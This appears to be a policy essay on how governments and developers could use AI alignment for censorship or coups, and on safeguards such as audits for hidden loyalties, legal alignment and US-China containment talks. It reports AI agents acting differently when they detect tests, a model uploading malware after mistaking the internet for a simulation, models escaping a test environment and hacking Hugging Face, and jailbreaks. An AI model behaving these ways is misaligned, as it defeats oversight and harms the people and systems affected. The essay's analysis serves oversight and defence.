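A simple filter looks for forbidden words. If a ministry used one to stop people from questioning its economic growth figure, the filter might block "false statistics" but miss a user who asked whether the economy had really done as well as everyone said. Developers now also use classifiers, programs that learn to recognise what a request means, partly because people who want bomb-making instructions disguise their questions. The same kind of classifier, trained on different examples, would catch the question about the economy.

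Developers can't stop criminals from using jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's restrictions, without also stopping citizens of repressive states. A criminal can use a jailbreak to get dangerous instructions, but a citizen can use one to get facts that the model learned in pretraining and was later trained to withhold. Ball and Hackemann discuss the view that jailbreaks are therefore a kind of "freedom insurance", like the VPNs that people use to get round internet censorship.

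They still oppose stopping alignment research, because unsafe models already hurt people and more autonomous ones could do far greater harm. They also argue that alignment is useful to censors, in response to the objection that a government can simply ban a model, as China does with Western ones. Everyone can see a ban, and it deprives firms and officials of a useful tool. Alignment lets a government keep the tool and remove only the answers it dislikes.

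Their remedies include giving independent auditors access to developers' alignment methods and data, keeping the market competitive, and teaching users to recognise manipulation. They acknowledge that nobody has worked out how public oversight should deal with a state that is itself the malicious actor. For that case they want standard tests of censorship that cover every region and don't need the developer's cooperation. A researcher abroad could run such tests even if the government objected, but only on models the public can use.

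### States cannot easily check one another's models

A government might sincerely promise that its country's models treat foreigners fairly and still be unable to prove it. Outside audits don't cover the versions that diplomats or generals use, and even full access to a model's parameters would not be enough, because nobody can yet tell from them whose interests the model serves.

Asking a model random questions is a slow way to find a rare bias. Suppose a model gives slanted advice only when a question mentions one disputed port, and one in a million ordinary questions mentions it. An inspector who asks 10,000 random questions has about a 1 per cent chance of triggering the bias. For a 95 per cent chance, she would need to ask about 3 million, and she would also have to recognise the slanted answer. She would find the bias much faster by asking about ports, but she would have to guess that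 subject first.

*Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) describes evidence that AI agents can often tell when they are being tested and behave differently when they do. The paper also discusses using advanced AI systems to evaluate others, which would at least allow evaluators to ask millions of questions. But rival states would each have to trust whoever built the evaluating system.

In the rivalry game described earlier, restraint was stable only if the chance of detecting a slanted model exceeded one third. The audits suggest that a careful team could exceed that threshold with public chatbots, on subjects it thought to test. There is no evidence that anyone could do so with military models.

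### Countries without their own models

Most countries have no leading AI developer and use models whose values someone else chose. Ball and Hackemann describe an industry in which a handful of companies, mainly in the United States and China, make these choices for everyone. Countries with large markets can at least bargain with these companies. Google once agreed to censor its search results to operate in China, but it would have had little reason to change its product for a country of five million people.

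Such a country can rent access to a closed foreign model, but the supplier or the supplier's government can withdraw that access. The American export controls on two Anthropic models in June 2026 lasted only a few weeks, but a hospital that depended on such a model could not wait that long. An open-weight model is safer in this respect, because nobody can recall a copy already running on the country's own computers. However, the copy may include another government's positions, as some of the Japanese models based on Qwen did.

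A weaker state could also use models from two rival powers and compare their answers. If the models disagree about a border dispute, for example, an official knows to look further. This costs much less than building a model and uses the powers' rivalry to the weaker state's advantage. It fails when both models have learned the same error, for instance from a third government's newspapers, or when both suppliers lose interest in the market.

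The interests of a weak state's government and its people can also diverge. If growth is near zero and the finance ministry controls every local newspaper, a foreign chatbot may be citizens' only source for the true figure. The ministry could call this foreign interference and demand a sovereign model, but citizens might be better off with a choice of imperfect foreign ones. Ball and Hackemann likewise argue that no single model can be fully neutral, and that having several to choose from protects people better.

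### Legal alignment when the ruler writes the law

Legal alignment means aligning AI with the law rather than with the wishes of a ruler or developer. Kolt and colleagues describe three ways to do it. A developer can train a system to obey the law, to interpret vague instructions by the methods judges use, or to follow legal models of a relationship, such as a trustee's duty to act in someone else's interest. The researchers prefer law to company rules because people in a democracy can help make the law and challenge it in court. They call legal alignment a "lower bound", meaning that it is necessary for a safe system but not sufficient.

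A related proposal, law-following AI, would have AI agents refuse illegal orders even from their own principals. This would be an obstacle to a ruler who wanted to use them to arrest opponents without a warrant. The ruler would first have to change the law, which takes time and usually happens in public, so courts, parties and protesters would have some warning.

A ruler who already controls the legislature could quickly change how legally aligned AI behaves by changing the law. Kolt and colleagues consider it an advantage that the target of legal alignment updates "automatically" when the law changes. But suppose the law requires the finance ministry to publish independent growth estimates, and the ruling party then makes those estimates a state secret. Every legally aligned model in the country could stop discussing them by the next day, whereas human officials might have delayed, resigned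 or leaked the figure.

Developers could try several repairs, each with a cost.

- They could freeze the law as it stood on a certain date. The model would then ignore good reforms along with bad ones.
- They could have the model follow only laws passed by the proper constitutional procedure. This would stop rule by decree, but not a ruler with enough votes to amend the constitution.
- They could have it refuse grossly unjust laws. Kolt and colleagues say that a well-aligned system must not comply with laws that support genocide or slavery. They are less sure about, say, a tax that exploits a powerless minority, and worry that a system which picks the laws it obeys would erode the equal application of law.
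- They could make international human-rights law the fallback. A ruler can't amend it alone, but can dispute what it means, and somebody would have to train the model to apply it against the government's objections.

The human-rights fallback seems the most promising, if developers limit it to clear and serious violations. It would not protect the growth figure in every case, because governments may lawfully keep some economic information secret for a time.

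Developers must also decide which country's law a model should follow. A model built in California might run on a server in Germany for a user in an autocracy. Following the user's law would let the autocratic government influence the model's answers, while following the developer's would apply California and US federal law to users around the world. Kolt and colleagues list both as options, along with the law of the place where the server is or where the people affected live.

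AI that always obeys the law can still help an oppressive government if it also enforces the law. Police officers today miss most minor offences, which leaves people some room to resist unjust rules. Kolt fears that much more advanced AI agents could detect and punish every violation, and so end civil disobedience. People might even face punishment before they could challenge a law in court. Dissidents could therefore be worse off under such agents than under careless human officials who sometimes break the law.

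### Specifications and clauses against illegitimate power

A model specification can forbid things the law permits. OpenAI's specification, as Lawfare quotes it, rules out helping with "persecution or mass surveillance", among other severe harms. Claude's constitution, which Anthropic published in January 2026, forbids helping any person or group to seize extreme and illegitimate control over society. The constitution treats a fair process, accountability and openness as signs that power is legitimate.

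Forethought's report on coups recommends clauses like these in both specifications and government contracts. It also recommends that models helping with AI research refuse to insert secret loyalties into other models. Otherwise, a leader who could not persuade any engineer to insert them might use a model instead.

Publication lets outsiders check whether a model behaves as its developer promised. Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026) reports that Neerav Kingsland of the Anthropic Institute, Anthropic's think tank, admitted on a panel that Claude does not always follow its constitution. In one case, the model Mythos 5 treated the real internet as a simulation and uploaded malware to a public software library, which arguably violated one of the constitution's absolute prohibitions. A model could break a clause against coups in the same way if it mistook a real coup for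 an exercise.

The developer can also change the text. A post on The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), an American legal blog, objects that Claude's constitution isn't a constitution, because Anthropic writes, interprets and enforces it. A real constitution binds the people in power partly because others interpret it.

A government has other ways around such clauses. Claude's constitution covers Anthropic's mainstream public models, and the company may train specialised models differently. Government customers are the most likely to ask for different training, and they also control armies. After the Pentagon dispute, a supplier has reason to fear that officials will treat built-in restrictions as a security risk. A clause against coups would rarely interfere with legitimate military work, but a developer might have to prove that to an unreceptive official.

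Kolt and colleagues propose giving outside researchers the right to see the specification and standing instructions that a deployed system actually uses, with trade secrets removed. For a secret military model, a parliamentary committee with security clearance could read them instead. Disclosure wouldn't stop a government that controlled the committee, but it would make an order to obey one man above the law harder to hide.

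Some people would go further and make certain clauses compulsory. Kolt points out that obeying the law is not among the absolute constraints in Claude's constitution, and suggests it could be. He quotes Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who accepts that a rule could in principle require every AI constitution to begin with the same overriding section. Such a section could forbid models from helping with a coup. A later government could also use it to require loyalty to itself, and every developer would already have a process for complying.

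### Separate suppliers and audits for hidden loyalties

Forethought recommends that armies buy AI systems from several providers, so that no single company can put a hidden loyalty into all of them. Suppose each of three developers independently has a 10 per cent chance of having put a hidden loyalty into its systems. The chance that all three have done so is 0.1 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for an army with one supplier. But the chance that at least one has done so rises to 27 per cent. Since a few battalions have sometimes been enough to seize power, the army would also have to make sure that no one supplier's systems could seize power alone.

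These figures depend on the suppliers being independent. Kolt warns that agents from seemingly separate sources may share one underlying model and therefore its flaws. Suppliers can also lose their independence by sharing a customer. The Pentagon ordered an "any lawful use" clause for all its AI contracts, and another government could order something much worse from every supplier at once. Using several suppliers therefore helps protect a government against a disloyal company, but gives the public much less protection against a disloyal head of state.

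To guard against a coup by a leader, Forethought also recommends that no single person be able to direct enough military AI to stage one. This follows an old practice of dividing command between forces. Dividing command slows decisions, which is a serious disadvantage in a war, and a leader could use an emergency to justify suspending the safeguard.

Audits for hidden loyalties would cover the model, its training data and the code used to train it. The data and code matter because a trigger may be rare, like the disputed port. An inspector might need millions of questions to find such a trigger by testing, but might find it in an afternoon by reading the examples that taught the model to respond to it. She could also compare digital fingerprints to confirm that the file she examined is the one on the army's computers, but would have to repeat this after every update.

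A government has good reason to support audits that check whether an AI is secretly loyal to its developer, but much less reason to allow an audit that might find a loyalty the government itself ordered. It could classify the results, replace the auditors or limit what they see. Auditors would be harder to silence if they reported to the legislature and the courts as well as the executive, and if those bodies had some technical staff of their own. Forethought wants both the executive and the legislature to develop this technical expertise.

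### Limits on what a government may dictate

A country can forbid official interference instead of relying on auditors to discover it. In *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, McMullan and Frazier (2026) argue that the US First Amendment, which protects free speech, already forbids some such interference. They expect politicians to target model specifications because a change to one can affect everything a later model learns, a political aide can read and edit one without technical help, and a change about patriotism or "wokeness" is easy to explain to voters.

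The argument concerns the specification more than the model's answers. Identifiable people write the specification, and a company publishes it as a statement of its values. For example, OpenAI's allows some white lies while Anthropic's forbids nearly all of them, and each choice expresses a view about honesty. Other parts, such as warnings to be careful with medical advice, are more like an instruction manual, and a government could regulate them more freely.

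A hypothetical law could force every AI constitution to forbid "wokeness" and every developer to certify its model as "biased" or "non-biased" using an official benchmark. Because the law would target particular ideas, a court would normally uphold it only if it was narrowly designed to serve a compelling public interest. The law would also compel speech. In 1974, the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from candidates they had criticised. By the same reasoning, Congress probably could not make every specification include the sentence "Treat official economic statistics as accurate."

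The government could reply that a specification is a set of machine instructions written in English. McMullan and Frazier think this argument works for the parts that read like a manual but not for the parts that express values. A claim of national security would be harder to defeat. Courts have accepted such claims against TikTok and Twitter, and AI companies have themselves stressed their technology's importance to national security.

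Barthold (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects AI*, argues more broadly that most current proposals to restrict what AI may say would fail in court. He asks conservatives and liberals to imagine their opponents in government dictating the answers. But Salib (2024), in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, argues that a model's answers don't communicate its makers' thoughts, any more than a child's words express her parents'. He still allows some protection when the government burdens human speech indirectly by regulating the tools people use to speak. If courts agreed with Salib, a government that could not edit the specification might be able to regulate the answers directly, and the protection McMullan and Frazier describe would matter much less.

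Free-speech law offers the weakest safeguard where the government is the customer. McMullan and Frazier accept that the government may refuse to buy models whose constitutions don't meet its requirements, the theory behind the 2025 order against "woke AI". Legal Theory Blog's *Lee on Constitutional Rights for Frontier AI Companies* (2026) presents an article by the law professor Thomas Lee that opposes giving AI developers any constitutional rights in government contracts. Free-speech law could therefore stop officials from editing a citizen's chatbot while doing little about the models that soldiers and police use.

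The First Amendment leaves room for one useful kind of rule, mandatory disclosure. McMullan and Frazier think the government could require developers to publish their constitutions, or to disclose whether the constitutions contain certain provisions, because these are plain facts. But it could not make a developer call its model "unbiased" or "patriotic". Countries without independent courts could copy all these rules and gain very little.

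### Government ownership and company values

Some proposals would give the government more direct control over developers. Senator Bernie Sanders argued that the government should own half of each large AI company, and news reports described talks between Trump administration officials and developers about shares or profits. Adam Thierer rejects both approaches in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (June 2026), written for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. He calls outright ownership "hard" nationalisation and such partnerships "soft" nationalisation.

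Thierer mainly argues that competition reveals which ideas work. If the government owned part of the industry, officials would have to decide which companies and technical solutions to support, and might favour the ones the government already owned. He also thinks ownership could endanger speech and freedom. Ownership would make it easier to align AI with the regime's interests, since a government with half the shares could influence a model's answers through the board, without passing a law that anyone could challenge. Thierer does accept some rules, and prefers taxes and regulations that apply to businesses in general.

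A company free from government control still chooses its models' values without having been elected. Ball and Hackemann give the example of Elon Musk, who announced that he would "fix" answers he disagreed with from Grok, his company's model. After such interventions, Grok promoted claims of a genocide of white people in South Africa. An instruction to be more "politically incorrect" also led it to praise Hitler. A private owner can therefore quickly make changes that a government might need a law to make, and Ball and Hackemann note that the First Amendment may partly protect the owner in doing so.

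Thierer could answer that Grok's users were free to leave. That is true of people who choose their own chatbot but less true of employees whose company chose it for them, and being free to leave helps only people who notice the slant. Competition still matters a great deal, because one government can bind every company in its territory, while no company yet controls all the others. The Grok example shows that developers need some public check, but not that the people now in office should write the AI's values.

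*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a council of 100 randomly chosen Americans as a safeguard. Members would study AI for three months and then serve for two years. They would select three constitutions from drafts by AI companies, research organisations and members of the public who had collected 100,000 signatures. A developer that wanted certain federal contracts would have to train its model on one of the three, but the requirement would not cover its other models.

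Random selection makes it hard for a president to pack the council. But the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, would help prepare the training materials, screen the drafts and recommend changes. A president who controlled the Center could steer the council without choosing any of its members. An independent secretariat would reduce that risk. To do much to prevent a coup, the plan would also have to cover national security systems, which the current purchasing principles exempt.

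### What rival governments could agree on

In the last week of September 2026, after a summit between President Trump and President Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). The United States said both sides had agreed to that name. Beijing said it valued Washington's use of the term, but its own statement of 26 September called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (The Express Tribune, *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*). The next exchange was due by November.

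The two names suggest different agendas. Talks about superintelligence could focus on future systems that neither government might be able to control, while talks about AI could also cover chips, trade and current chatbots. Diplomats often leave such differences unresolved to get talks started, so this one need not prevent them.

Commentators also disagree about whether a model's nationality indicates how safe it is. In October 2026, the Chinese state newspaper China Daily published Li Yang's column *Dividing AI into 'virtuous' West, 'sinister' others risky algorithm*, a response to a Guardian article that warned Britain against cheap Chinese AI. Li lists recent failures of American systems, including the OpenAI models that escaped their test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. He adds that organisations can download, inspect and run Chinese open models themselves, while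 Western governments buy closed systems whose makers can hide behind commercial secrecy.

Li is right that a model isn't safe just because it is American, and that buyers have more control over sensitive data when they run a model on their own computers. But his examples concern hacking and faulty security, and he doesn't address the audits in which Chinese models refused lawful political requests about China far more often than American ones did. His objection is a good argument for testing every country's models the same way, including testing Chinese ones for censorship.

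Rivals can cooperate on containment, which means keeping AI agents inside the systems their operators have authorised them to use, without settling that argument. Chinese and American officials may disagree about what a chatbot should say about Taiwan, but neither side wants an escaped agent in a power grid. Governments have made agreements of this kind before. In November 2024, despite disagreeing on much else, President Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

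An incident report could also avoid value judgments. It might record when an agent left its permitted system, which computers it reached, whether it was still running and how to stop it. That would help the other government tell an accident from an attack, which could matter within hours. The two governments would need to define an incident by what a system did to computers or people. If the definition covered "harmful content", one government could report a chatbot's account of the Tiananmen protests as an incident and demand that the other contain it.

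They could probably also agree to protect the parameters of their most dangerous models from thieves and terrorists, because each would suffer if the other failed. Agreement is much less likely when one state has to judge the other's values. They won't agree on what counts as illegitimate power, since one of them is a one-party state, and neither will readily let the other inspect its military models for loyalty. A promise not to slant answers for foreign users falls between these cases. Outside researchers could partly check compliance in public models, but the two states would dispute which answers were slanted.

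Cooperation between two governments on containment would not help a citizen whose own government misleads her. It could even strengthen both governments' control if they used shared safety rules to justify supervising domestic developers more closely. She has to depend mainly on safeguards inside her country and on researchers and models outside it.

| Safeguard | Threat addressed | Who enforces it | How it fails |
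|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scores for safety and politics | A loyalty test that passes for a safety test | Legislature and courts | The government keeps the political test secret |
| Public tests of censorship | Suppressed answers in public models | Researchers in any country | They can't reach models that only officials use |
| Models from rival countries | A weak state's dependence on one foreign power | The weak state's own officials | Both models repeat the same error, or both suppliers leave |
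| Legal alignment | Illegal orders | Developers, auditors and courts | The ruler changes the law or controls the courts |
| Published clauses against illegitimate power | Coups, persecution and mass surveillance | Mainly the developer | The model breaks the rule, or the government gets a version without it |
| Separate suppliers | One company's hidden loyalty in a whole army | Purchasing officials and the legislature | The leader gives every supplier the same order, or they share a base model |
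| Audits for hidden loyalties | Secret obedience to a developer or leader | Auditors who answer to several branches of government | The government classifies the results or deploys a different model |
| Limits on what government may dictate | Official editing of a public model's values | Independent courts | The government uses its buying power or pleads national security |
| A citizens' council on AI constitutions | Values chosen only by officials or companies | Purchasing rules | The executive controls what the council learns and which drafts it sees |
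| Containment and incident reports between states | Accidents that cross borders | Each government, under pressure from the other | A government hides an accident or calls political speech an incident |
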